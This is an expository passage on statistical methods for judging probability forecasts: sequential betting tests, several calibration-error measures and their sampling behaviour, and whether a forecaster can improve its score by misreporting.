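Henzi and Ziegel use another correction in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), which compares two forecasters of the same yes-or-no events. They multiply current wealth by the smallest factor that any pending bet could return. Arnold and colleagues warn that this can be very conservative, because a bold bet may return almost nothing. The correction is small for modest bets. For example, a bet at 0.6 against a forecast of 0.7 returns at least 6/7, so average wealth needs to reach only about 23 instead of 20.

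None of these corrections deals with questions that can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 0.3 chance to each of a hundred events happening by December. By June, perhaps 15 have happened, so 15 questions have resolved, all Yes. An evaluator who counted only the resolved questions would think the forecasts were far too low. Waiting until each question's deadline to record its outcome avoids this error.

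When a language model answers a thousand questions at once, the evaluator can multiply the e-values from the individual bets only under an assumption such as independence, which a shared cause such as a recession would violate. Without any assumption about how the events are related, the evaluator can only average the e-values, and that average can hardly be large.

### Weather and inflation forecasts

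The main applications so far involve forecasts of quantities, such as temperature, rather than yes-or-no events. To test such a forecast, the evaluator records the probability it gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance that the temperature would be at most 20 degrees, and it was exactly 20, the evaluator records 0.9. Over many calibrated forecasts, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The evaluator estimates their distribution from past forecasts and bets that the next number will follow that distribution.

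Arnold and colleagues tested statistically corrected forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations. The forecasts were made one to three days ahead and covered 2009 to March 2014. The researchers used the first year only to learn the bets.

For one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin, the results over the whole period looked almost even, and the final e-value was close to zero, although it had exceeded $10^7$ at the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled in the full record. The 2011 peak is still valid grounds for rejecting calibration, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest e-value ever reached. At Helgoland, evidence against the temperature forecasts grew mostly in the first half of each year, which pointed to a seasonal bias that the correction had missed.

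In their simulations with 360 forecasts, the sequential tests had about as much power as established tests if the evaluator stopped when wealth reached the threshold, but less if the evaluator looked only at the final wealth.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applies the method to nine forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The forecasts simulate real-time use, with only data up to each month, and cover horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The paper compares the e-values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks evenness once, over the whole record.

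Three Bayesian vector autoregressions, models that forecast several economic series together, failed most clearly. Their US forecasts were too confident during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when their e-values rose to between $10^{15}$ and $10^{36}$. Chance could hardly explain values this large, even though 108 combinations of model, region and horizon might produce about one false rejection at the 1% level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject these models' one-month forecasts.

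Another model summarizes many economic series by a few common factors. Its one-month US forecasts were too uncertain in the 1990s and too confident in the early 2000s. The e-value reached about $10^4$ in the 1990s and then fell, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full record gave a p-value of 0.97, which is no evidence of miscalibration. In the euro area, the same model's e-value stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then rose to about $10^7$.

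The sequential test may have missed some failures at long horizons. For twelve-month forecasts of euro area inflation based on a rolling average, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was 0.01 but the e-value stayed flat. There were at most 175 forecasts, so the twelve sequences averaged fewer than 15 each. But the p-value is hard to trust, because forecasts that overlap by eleven months are far from independent.

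Grob and colleagues conclude that simpler models often gave the most trustworthy estimates of uncertainty. Their one-month US results only partly support this, because three simple models showed notable miscalibration and the e-value for the rolling average reached about $10^{34}$.

### When no bet makes money

If wealth never reaches the threshold, the evaluator's chosen bets didn't make enough money, but other bets might have. For example, if dry and wet days alternate and the forecast is always 0.5, an evaluator who bets on the overall frequency of rain will win almost nothing. An evaluator who notices the pattern can nearly double their wealth every day.

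Wealth can fall even when the forecasts are miscalibrated, because the error may have changed direction, as at Schwerin, while the learned bets still target the old direction. Rising wealth shows only that the forecasts and the recorded outcomes disagree, which could be due to a change in either the model or the grader.

An evaluator can guard against several kinds of error by dividing the initial wealth equally among different betting strategies. The total wealth still gives a valid test, and with ten strategies it is never less than a tenth of what the best one would have reached alone. At the average growth rate in the example with forecasts of 0.7, this would delay rejection by at most about 100 outcomes. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, take a related approach to wind forecasts for many places at once. They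 test features such as the average wind speed and the variation between places separately, so a rejection also shows what is wrong with the forecasts.

A forecaster who knows the betting rule may be able to avoid losing without knowing anything about the events. If the evaluator bets at the overall running frequency, the forecaster can announce that frequency, and the stake will always be zero. More generally, suppose the stake varies continuously with the forecast. If it is positive for some forecasts and negative for others, it must be zero for some forecast, and the forecaster can choose that one. If the stake is always positive, the forecaster can announce 1, and if it is always negative, the forecaster can announce 0. The evaluator cannot gain in either case. Statisticians call this strategy *defensive forecasting*. It needs no randomness, and it keeps the evaluator's wealth from ever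 rising above 1.

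## Estimating calibration error from a finite record

A test that rejects calibration does not show how large the miscalibration is. To measure its size, evaluators usually report an ECE computed from a few hundred or a few thousand forecasts. They intend it as an estimate of the ECE on further questions of the same kind, but it is usually too high. To explain why, we assume for now that each question is drawn independently from a large pool.

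### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers T questions and spreads its forecasts evenly over ten bins, so each bin holds T/10 of them. In a bin with an event rate of about p, the observed frequency has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(T/10)}$. A normally distributed quantity lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ standard deviations from its mean. The ECE counts gaps in both directions as positive, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Over bins centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ averages about 0.397, which gives

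$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}]\approx\frac{0.80\times0.397}{\sqrt{T/10}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt T}.$$

A perfect forecaster therefore has an expected ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 forecasts and 0.10 on 100. By the same approximation, about one in twenty of its records would have an ECE above 0.045 with 1,000 forecasts, or above 0.14 with 100.

The bias shrinks as real miscalibration grows, so subtracting the expected noise does not correct the estimate. If events occurred 5 percentage points less often than forecast in every bin, the expected ECE on 1,000 forecasts would be about 0.055. This is only 0.005 above the true value, because most chance errors are almost equally likely to widen or narrow a real gap.

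Using more bins adds noise to the ECE. With 1,000 forecasts, a perfect forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.023 with five bins and 0.044 with twenty. If every forecast has its own bin, the ECE is the average distance between forecast and outcome. For a perfect forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is about 1/3 however long the record. Using fewer bins can hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

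### Distance to calibration

The ECE can also jump when forecasts barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) considers two equally common kinds of event, one certain and the other impossible. A forecast of 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead gives 0.51 for the certain events and 0.49 for the impossible ones, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.49. Binned ECE depends on the number of bins. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts and the binned ECE is 0.49, while with eleven, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and it is 0.

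This sensitivity matters most when forecasts rarely repeat. A neural network usually gives a different number for each input, so Błasiok and colleagues expect its ECE to greatly overstate how far it is from being calibrated. A language model's token probabilities also rarely repeat, but the probabilities it states tend to be round numbers, which repeat more often.

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring miscalibration by the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated. They call this the *distance to calibration*:

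$$\mathrm{dCE}=\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|p-g|,$$

where p is the original forecast for an event and g is the new one. In the example, moving both forecasts to 0.5 changes each by 0.01, so the distance is 0.01. The distance never exceeds the ECE, because replacing each forecast with the frequency of its events makes the forecasts calibrated and changes them by the ECE on average. It also has no jumps. If the forecasts move by ε on average, the distance changes by at most ε, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out.

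The distance depends on the event rates, which nobody observes. Suppose a forecaster says 0.4 for fifty events and 0.6 for another fifty, and half of each group occur. If every event had a rate of 1/2, the only calibrated forecast would be 0.5 for all of them, and the distance would be 0.1. Suppose instead that the events that occurred were certain and the others were impossible. Raising the forecast for five certain events from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowering it for five impossible ones from 0.6 to 0.4 would leave 20 occurrences among the fifty events at 0.4 and 30 among the fifty at 0.6. Those forecasts are calibrated and differ from the originals by only 0.02 on average, so the same record is consistent with a distance of 0.1 and with a distance of at most 0.02.

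Błasiok and colleagues prove that the same forecasts and outcomes can be compatible with a distance from calibration of order α and with one of order α², but not with a wider range.

Calibration distance would be hard to compute even if all the event rates were known. Each set of calibrated forecasts comes from dividing the events into groups and assigning each group its own frequency, and the number of possible groupings is enormous. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, shows that finding the best grouping is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast method exists. For a finite record, where the outcomes are known and all events count equally, Qiao gives an exact method whose running time grows as $T^4$, where $T$ is the number of events.

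The distance for a record can be far below the distance for the pool of questions it came from, as in the example, where the two are 0.02 and 0.1. Qiao proves that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ forecasts are enough to avoid overstating the pool's distance by more than ε. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 forecasts for an error of 0.1. To avoid understating the distance as well, the number of forecasts must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct cases in the pool.

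### Smooth calibration error

An easier quantity to estimate is the *smooth calibration error*, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008. It multiplies each forecast error by a weight that depends on the forecast, and takes the largest average that any permitted weights can produce:

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_{w}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t).$$

The weights must lie between −1 and 1 and can change no faster than the forecast. Without the limit on how fast they change, the best choice would be 1 wherever events occurred more often than forecast and −1 wherever they occurred less often, which would give the ECE. With the limit, nearby forecasts have nearly the same weight, so their errors can cancel. In the example with forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, and the smooth calibration error is only about 0.005.

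Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth calibration error is between half and twice the smallest distance to calibration compatible with the forecasts and outcomes. An evaluator can compute the smooth calibration error by linear programming and estimate it to within $\varepsilon$ from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ forecasts, however many different values the forecaster uses.

For evaluators who prefer bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the score. The total is at least the distance to calibration, whereas the ordinary binned ECE can be smaller. But with ten bins, this adds 0.1 to every score, so the total can't show that a forecaster's distance to calibration is below 0.1.

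People who act on forecasts can do badly even when the distance to calibration is small. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example in which 75% of events occur, and the forecaster says 0.74 for those that occur and 0.76 for those that don't. Changing every forecast to 0.75 would make them calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. But a user who can buy tickets at 0.75 that pay 1 if the event occurs will buy only when the forecast is 0.76. Out of a hundred events, this user buys tickets only for the 25 that don't occur, losing 18.75, and misses a gain of 18.75 on the other 75.

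The smooth calibration error has the same weakness. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that forecasts can do well on it and still have a much worse expected score, under some proper scoring rule, than they would after being reinterpreted. The ECE in the ticket example is 0.385, so the sudden jump that makes the ECE hard to estimate also reflects a real danger to users.

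### A perfect forecaster with high regret

Bairaktari and colleagues show that no calibration measure can both limit the losses of everyone who trusts the forecasts and be estimated from a finite record, though an ideal measure would have both properties.

Their example is a forecaster whose probabilities are spread uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3 and always equal the event rates. Take a user who announces the forecast and loses its squared difference from the outcome. Because the forecasts come from a continuous range, all of them are different, and a swap rule can replace each announcement with the outcome of that one event. This reduces the loss to zero, so the swap regret per forecast on the record is

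$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2\;\ge\;\left(\frac13\right)^2=\frac19.$$

The inequality holds because every forecast is at least 1/3 away from both 0 and 1. The typical value is about 0.24. A longer record doesn't reduce it, since each new forecast is a new value that the swap rule can treat separately.

Some measures are never smaller than the swap regret of a trusting user with payoffs between 0 and 1. On this record, any such measure is at least 1/9 at every sample size, even though the forecaster is perfect. To be estimable in the sense Bairaktari and colleagues use, a measure would have to approach zero on longer and longer records from a perfect forecaster, so no such measure is estimable. The Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), the largest swap regret of any trusting user, is one example. Twice the ECE is another, because it is never smaller than the CDL.

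A more sophisticated estimator would not help. Another forecaster could use a billion different values between 1/3 and 2/3. Before the test, someone tosses a coin for each value, with that value as the chance of heads, and the result decides every event that receives that forecast. Anyone with the list of results could predict every event, so the swap regret is at least 1/9, both in the whole pool and on the record. Yet in a sample of 1,000 forecasts, the chance that any value appears twice is about 1 in 2,000. Without a repeated value, nothing in the record distinguishes this forecaster from the perfect one.

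Rossellini and colleagues prove a related limit on building forecasters. Suppose a method learns from n examples and guarantees a low ECE whatever process generates the data. It must then usually produce a forecaster that draws most of its forecasts from at most about n² values, unless the outcomes are almost perfectly predictable. Common methods such as logistic regression therefore cannot offer this guarantee, because their forecasts vary continuously. The difficulty disappears if a forecaster uses only a few values, such as multiples of 5%, and the record contains many forecasts at each.

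### Limiting how users reinterpret forecasts

One way around the impossibility is to compare trusting users only with people who reinterpret the forecasts in a sensible way. Rossellini and colleagues argue that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. They therefore consider only *monotone* reinterpretations, which preserve the order of the forecasts, and propose the *cutoff calibration error*:

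$$\mathrm{Cutoff}=\max_{I}\ \left|\frac1T\sum_{t:\,p_t\in I}(y_t-p_t)\right|,$$

where I can be any interval of forecasts. To compute it, an evaluator can sort the forecasts and keep a running total of the errors $y_t-p_t$, starting from zero and adding equal forecasts together. The difference between the highest and lowest totals, divided by T, is the cutoff calibration error.

A user who chooses between two actions, such as buying or refusing a ticket, loses at most twice this error compared with using the best monotone reinterpretation of the forecasts. In the example with forecasts of 0.74 and 0.76, the error is about 0.19, so it detects a danger that the distance to calibration does not.

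The cutoff calibration error is also easier to estimate than the ECE. For a perfect forecaster with evenly spread forecasts, the running total behaves like a random walk, and the expected score is about $0.65/\sqrt T$, or 0.02 for 1,000 forecasts. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the score on n forecasts is within

$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

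of its true value. This holds for every source of independent questions, but the constant makes it impractical. At 95% confidence, the interval covers every possible score until n is about 500, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 200,000 forecasts.

The cutoff calibration error can be small despite large errors if they alternate in direction between neighbouring forecast values. Suppose a forecaster uses the ten values from 0.51 to 0.60 equally often. Events occur 20 percentage points more often than forecast at 0.51, 20 points less often at 0.52, and so on. The ECE is 0.20, but the cutoff calibration error is only 0.02. With tickets priced at 0.555, someone who knew the pattern would earn 0.105 more per forecast than someone who trusted the forecasts. This difference matters only if someone could learn the pattern and act on it.

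The protection weakens for users with more than two actions. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a result by Roth and Shi that swap regret is at most a constant times the number of actions times the cutoff calibration error. This bound is too large to be useful when a user has many possible actions, such as when choosing an amount to invest.

Monotone reinterpretations are only one possible family. According to Bairaktari and colleagues, Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for any chosen family, the difficulty of estimation depends on its *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of forecast values that the family, combined with a cutoff, can divide into two groups in every possible way. It is small for monotone reinterpretations and infinite for the family of all reinterpretations, which is why the ECE is so hard to estimate. Bairaktari and colleagues object that the choice of family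 is arbitrary and relies on assumptions about the forecaster's mistakes that are hard to check.

### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to keep every reinterpretation and instead change how users respond to forecasts. If users round forecasts before acting, many forecasts lead to the same action, and a swap rule can no longer treat each one separately. Users can do this themselves, whatever mistakes the forecaster makes.

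The binned ECE is adequate for such users if they round forecasts in the same way as the evaluator, because twice the binned ECE is then an upper limit on their swap regret. As in Hart's proof, the errors from rounding and from chance balance at about $T^{1/3}$ bins for a record of $T$ forecasts, which gives an error of order $T^{-1/3}$ per forecast. By this rule, the customary ten bins suit a record of 1,000 forecasts, and about five suit a record of 100.

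Their own measure, *Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss* (SCDL), has a faster rate. The evaluator chooses a number m and randomly rounds each forecast to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, so that its average is unchanged. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of forecasts that end up at j/m, and $q_j$ the frequency of the event among them. Writing $x_+$ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the score for this m is

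$$\mathrm{SCDL}_m=\max_{i}\left[\sum_{j\le i}\pi_j\left(q_j-\tfrac{i+1}{m}\right)_+ +\sum_{j>i}\pi_j\left(\tfrac{i}{m}-q_j\right)_+\right].$$

The formula is easiest to understand by imagining a user who can buy tickets at a price between i/m and (i+1)/m. The user refuses when the rounded forecast is i/m or lower and buys when it is higher. The first sum adds up the gains missed on refused tickets, and the second the losses on purchased ones. Both sums use the end of the price range farther from the rounded forecast as the price, so rounding alone never makes a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated.

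The ECE adds up the chance errors from every bin, whereas at any one price, chance errors affect the SCDL only in bins where they could push the frequency to the wrong side of that price. The SCDL can therefore use about $\sqrt T$ bins without too much noise when the forecaster is perfect.

To choose m, the evaluator tries powers of two and balances the score against the coarseness of the grid:

$$\mathrm{SCDL}=\min_{m\in\{2,4,8,\dots\}}\max\left\{\mathrm{SCDL}_m,\tfrac1m\right\}.$$

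For a forecaster who always says 0.7 when events occur 60% of the time, the calculation gives:

| m | $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ | 1/m | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 32 | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| 64 | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.072 |

The SCDL is the smallest number in the last column, 0.056, compared with an ECE of 0.10. For any payoffs between 0 and 1, users who round to the matching grid have a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL, or about 0.23 here. This bound is loose, since someone buying tickets at a fixed price would lose at most 0.10 per forecast.

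The following table compares the measures, using the rates that Bairaktari and colleagues give for a perfect forecaster's score on T forecasts.

| Measure | What a low score guarantees | Score from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | No direct limit on swap regret | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Its square root | Low swap regret for users who adapt their response | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Cutoff calibration error | Little to gain from monotone reinterpretation | $T^{-1/2}$ |
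| Binned ECE with about $T^{1/3}$ bins | Low swap regret for users who round | $T^{-1/3}$ |
| SCDL | Low swap regret for users who round | at most $T^{-1/2}\log T$ |

No measure that protects all users in this way can improve on $T^{-1/2}$, for the same reason that no forecaster can guarantee every user a total regret below order $\sqrt T$ on fair coin tosses. The SCDL is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. But that factor is large at ordinary sample sizes. If the constants were equal, $T^{-1/2}\log T$ would fall below $T^{-1/3}$ only after about 24 million forecasts.

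The simulations are more informative in practice. Following a design by Rossellini and colleagues, Bairaktari and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 examples, varied how poorly it suited the true event rates, and estimated each measure from 1,000 forecasts. When the model suited the data, the SCDL averaged 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.003, while the ten-bin ECE averaged 0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.011. With a moderately unsuitable model, the SCDL averaged 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and the ECE averaged 0.117 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The SCDL's standard deviations are smaller partly because its scores are smaller. With the moderately unsuitable model, the standard deviation was 17% of the average for the SCDL and 13% for the ECE.

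In 200 versions of the simulation, Bairaktari and colleagues also compared the scores with the swap regret of a user who acts when the forecast is at least 0.35. All the measures except the smooth calibration error tracked this regret closely. When the researchers replaced each forecast p with 1 − p, the cutoff calibration error no longer tracked the regret closely. The SCDL tracked it moderately well, and the ten-bin ECE still tracked it closely. These results support rounding over a restriction to monotone rules, but they don't show that the SCDL is a better guide to users' losses than the binned ECE.

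### What to report

To make a calibration score interpretable, a tester should report the number and position of the bins, the number of forecasts, the score expected from a perfect forecaster, and an interval. The tester should choose the bins before seeing the outcomes, because changing them afterwards can change which of two models looks better calibrated.

A tester can find the perfect forecaster's expected score without knowing any event rates. The tester keeps the actual forecasts, draws an artificial outcome for each one with the stated probability, and computes the score. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what scores the forecaster would get if every stated probability were correct. The method works for any of these measures.

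Suppose a model has a ten-bin ECE of 0.06 on 500 forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.045 and would reach 0.06 or more about one time in twelve, so this result is weak evidence of miscalibration.

The benchmark has to be computed separately for each model. If another model gave a probability of 0.05 on 250 of the same 500 questions and 0.95 on the other 250, its expected ECE would be about 0.011 if it were perfectly calibrated. An ECE of 0.04 for that model would be much stronger evidence of miscalibration than the first model's 0.06.

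Resampling the record is a common way to get an interval, but it is unreliable for the ECE because it adds more noise to a score that noise has already inflated. A more cautious method uses the fact that the observed ECE can differ from the true binned ECE by at most the average size of the chance gaps. With 500 evenly spread forecasts, that average is below about 0.063 in 95% of records, so an observed ECE of 0.06 is compatible with a true binned ECE anywhere from 0 to about 0.12. The full ECE could be larger, because errors can cancel within a bin.

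Both the benchmark and the interval assume independent events. If a hundred of the questions depend on whether there is a recession, the real uncertainty is much larger than the interval suggests. The number of separate causes is then a better guide to the effective sample size than the number of questions.

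## Whether a forecaster gains by misreporting

If a forecaster knows every event rate and reports it honestly, its forecasts are calibrated in the long run, by Dawid's theorem. But any finite record contains chance errors, and most calibration measures penalize the forecaster for them, so it can often improve its score by misreporting the rates.

### Cancelling chance errors

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with three blocks of events. With 300 rounds, for example, the first 100 events are fair coin tosses, the next 100 never occur and the last 100 always occur. The forecaster knows all this in advance and sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

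An honest forecaster says 1/2 in the first block, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. The forecasts of 0 and 1 are always right, but the number of heads in the first block differs from 50 by about 4 on average. The honest forecaster therefore has an expected total calibration error of about 4, or an ECE of 0.013.

A strategic forecaster also gives 1/2 for the coin tosses. If 54 of them land heads, it then gives 1/2 for eight events that it knows will not occur. Of the 108 events given a forecast of 1/2, 54 occur, so its ECE is 0. If fewer than half the tosses land heads, it gives 1/2 for some of the events that are certain to occur. There are always enough events with known outcomes to cancel the imbalance, so its ECE is always 0. Its users are worse off, though. Anyone who uses its forecasts to buy tickets at 0.4 that pay 1 if the event occurs would buy one for each of the eight impossible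 events and lose 3.2.

The example goes back to Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024). *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* arranges the events in groups of three: a coin toss, an event that never occurs and one that always does. After each toss, the forecaster reports 1/2 for whichever of the next two events has the opposite outcome. This keeps the record balanced throughout, but it requires 100 false reports in 300 rounds instead of about eight.

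A forecaster can gain from misreporting even when no event is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events whose rates stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster has a total smooth calibration error of order $\sqrt T$ after T rounds, while a strategic one can keep it to a power of $\log T$. For example, a forecaster can raise its forecasts slightly after more events have occurred than it predicted, and lower them slightly after fewer have. The new errors tend to offset the old ones, and they largely cancel because smooth calibration error gives neighbouring forecasts almost the same weight.

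A forecaster can sometimes improve its score by misreporting even if it sees no outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that a forecaster who replaces all its forecasts with their average never gets a worse ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error or distance to calibration. The ECE groups events by their forecast and adds up the absolute net error of each group. A constant forecast puts all events in one group, so errors in opposite directions cancel across the whole record.

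For example, take 300 independent events with different rates, spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster gives each event a different forecast, so its ECE is the average distance between forecast and outcome, about 0.48. A forecaster that always forecasts 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.02. One that always forecasts 0.6, and is therefore miscalibrated, still has an ECE of only about 0.10. Sorting the forecasts into ten equal-width bins reduces the honest forecaster's expected ECE to about 0.045, which is still twice that of the forecaster that always forecasts 0.5.

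### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

Haghtalab and colleagues set out three properties that a calibration measure should have. They count penalties as totals over T forecasts.

A measure is *complete* if accurate forecasts receive a small penalty. A forecaster who reports 1 for every event that occurs and 0 for every other event must receive no penalty. If the events are independent and all have the same rate, the expected penalty per forecast for reporting that rate must approach zero as the number of forecasts, T, grows.

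A measure is *sound* if it heavily penalizes inaccurate forecasts. The penalty must grow in proportion to T both for a forecaster who always predicts the opposite of what happens and for one who keeps reporting the wrong rate for independent events that share a single rate.

A measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the event rates cannot lower its expected penalty by reporting anything other than those rates. Here an event's rate is its probability given all the outcomes so far. Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. A measure that always gives 0 is truthful and complete, but it is useless because it is not sound.

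The table gives the results of Haghtalab and colleagues for the main measures. Where a forecaster can do better by misreporting, the last column compares an honest forecaster with a strategic one on the events the researchers used to show this.

| Measure | Complete | Sound | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, largest swap regret | Yes | Yes | No: honest penalty of order $T$, strategic penalty 0 |
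| Smooth calibration error, distance to calibration, two related measures | Yes | Yes | No: honest penalty of order $\sqrt T$, strategic penalty 0 |
| U-calibration error | Yes | Yes | No: honest penalty of order $\sqrt T$, strategic penalty bounded by a constant |
| Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Up to a constant factor |

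Proper scoring rules are truthful by definition, but they also penalize forecasters when events are unpredictable. A forecaster who honestly reports 1/2 for each of T fair coin tosses has a total squared error of T/4, which grows in proportion to T, so the Brier score is not complete.

In the three-block example, the honest forecaster's total squared error is 25, all of it from the coin tosses. The strategic forecaster adds 0.25 for each false report, which brings its expected total to about 27, so the honest forecaster has the better expected Brier score.

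On its own, the miscalibration part of the Brier score is complete but not truthful. When 54 of the 100 tosses land heads, the honest forecaster has a miscalibration of 0.16 and a refinement of 24.84. The strategic forecaster reduces its miscalibration to 0 by mixing impossible events with the coin tosses, but this raises its refinement to 27.

### Scoring random subsets of rounds

Haghtalab and colleagues introduced the *subsampled smooth calibration error*, or SSCE, to make this kind of cancellation less effective. The evaluator tosses a coin for each round to decide whether it counts, computes the smooth calibration error on the rounds that count, and averages the result over all possible selections:

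$$\mathrm{SSCE}=\mathbb{E}_S\left[\max_w\sum_{t\in S}w(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\right].$$

Here S is the random set of rounds, and the weights w must satisfy the same limits as in the ordinary smooth calibration error.

A strategic forecaster that balances the full record cannot also balance every subset of it. In the three-block example, it offsets four extra heads with eight false reports, but a random subset might include all four extra heads and only two of the false reports. Without subsampling, the honest forecaster's error is 4 and the strategic forecaster's is 0. With subsampling, their expected errors (SSCE) are about 2.8 and 2.1. The false reports still help, but much less, because each one adds chance error to the subsets.

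More generally, an honest forecaster's expected SSCE is never more than a constant times the lowest that any forecaster could achieve. For independent events with rates $q_t$, the proof compares both forecasters with

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(1-q_t)},$$

the standard deviation of the number of events that occur. An honest forecaster's SSCE is at most of order σ, apart from a small logarithmic term that a more careful proof removes.

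No strategy can do much better than this. Any forecast misses the outcome by at least 1/2 with probability at least $q_t(1-q_t)$, so the forecaster can expect about $\sigma^2$ or more such misses. Even if these misses cancel in the full record, a random selection of them leaves an imbalance of order $\sigma$.

The proof is harder when events depend on one another. For example, a process might stop producing uncertain events as soon as there is a large surplus of heads, which leaves the honest forecaster with an unusually large error for the number of tosses. Haghtalab and colleagues deal with this by dividing the record into stretches, each with roughly twice the total variance of the one before, and bounding the error in each separately.

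### Exact truthfulness when all forecasts come first

A forecaster cannot cancel past errors if it has to make every forecast before it sees any outcome. Hartline and colleagues study this *batch* setting and assume that the events are independent. They find that a measure called the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) is complete, sound and exactly truthful.

To compute the ATB, the evaluator divides the forecasts into two bins, those below a cutoff c and the rest. The evaluator adds up the errors $p_t-y_t$ in each bin, squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by $T^2$. The ATB is the average of this result over all cutoffs between 0 and 1.

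To see why the ATB is truthful, take any group B of forecasts. If the events are independent and have rates $q_t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(p_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right]=\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(p_t-q_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t\in B}q_t(1-q_t).$$

The last term is the variance of the number of occurrences in the group. Variances of independent events add, so the total over all groups is the same no matter how the forecaster's reports group the events. The forecaster can affect only the squared bias, $\bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(p_t-q_t)\bigr)^2$, and honest reports make it zero in every group.

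The usual squared version of binned ECE divides each bin's squared error by the number of forecasts in the bin, so each bin contributes about the same amount of chance error whether it holds ten forecasts or a hundred. This gives forecasters a reason to misreport, because moving all their forecasts from ten bins into one can cut the expected penalty from chance by a factor of about ten. Evaluators can keep the bins and make the measure truthful by sorting the forecasts and putting the same number in each bin, with ties broken at random.

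Dividing by $T^2$ makes the ATB complete as well. The variances add up to at most $T/4$, so after the division chance contributes at most $1/(4T)$, which goes to zero as the record grows. If every forecast has the same bias $b$ and all the forecasts share a bin, the squared total is about $b^2T^2$, so about $b^2$ remains after the division.

The guarantee requires the outcomes to be independent. In the earlier example of a hundred companies whose job cuts depend on whether there is a recession, the honest forecast of 0.5 for every company gives an expected ATB of 0.161. A forecaster who instead says 0.4 for half the companies and 0.6 for the others lowers the expected ATB to 0.146. The score falls because a cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6 splits the shared error between two bins, and squaring the two halves separately gives a smaller total than squaring the whole error.

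The batch requirement also matters because, if the forecaster in the three-block example sees the outcomes as they arrive, it can reduce its ATB to zero with the same false reports that gave it a perfect ECE.

### The impossibility of exact truthfulness in sequence

Gokul and colleagues proved that no sequential calibration measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even if events are independent. They explain the idea with a simple case in which the measure ignores the order of the rounds.

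Suppose there are 2n rounds. In each of the first n, the event is that a fair coin lands heads, and in each of the last n, the event is certain to occur. With probability $2^{-n}$, every toss lands tails. An honest forecaster's record then looks badly miscalibrated, because none of the n events it gave a probability of 1/2 occurred, although all n events it gave a probability of 1 did.

Consider a forecaster who is honest except after n tails in a row, when it continues to say 1/2 for the certain events. Half of all the events given 1/2 then occur, so the record looks perfectly calibrated. When n is large, a complete and sound measure must give this record a lower penalty than the honest one. The two forecasters have identical records in every other case, so the dishonest one has the lower expected penalty. The measure is therefore not exactly truthful, even though the opportunity to lie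 is rare (once in 1,024 attempts when n = 10).

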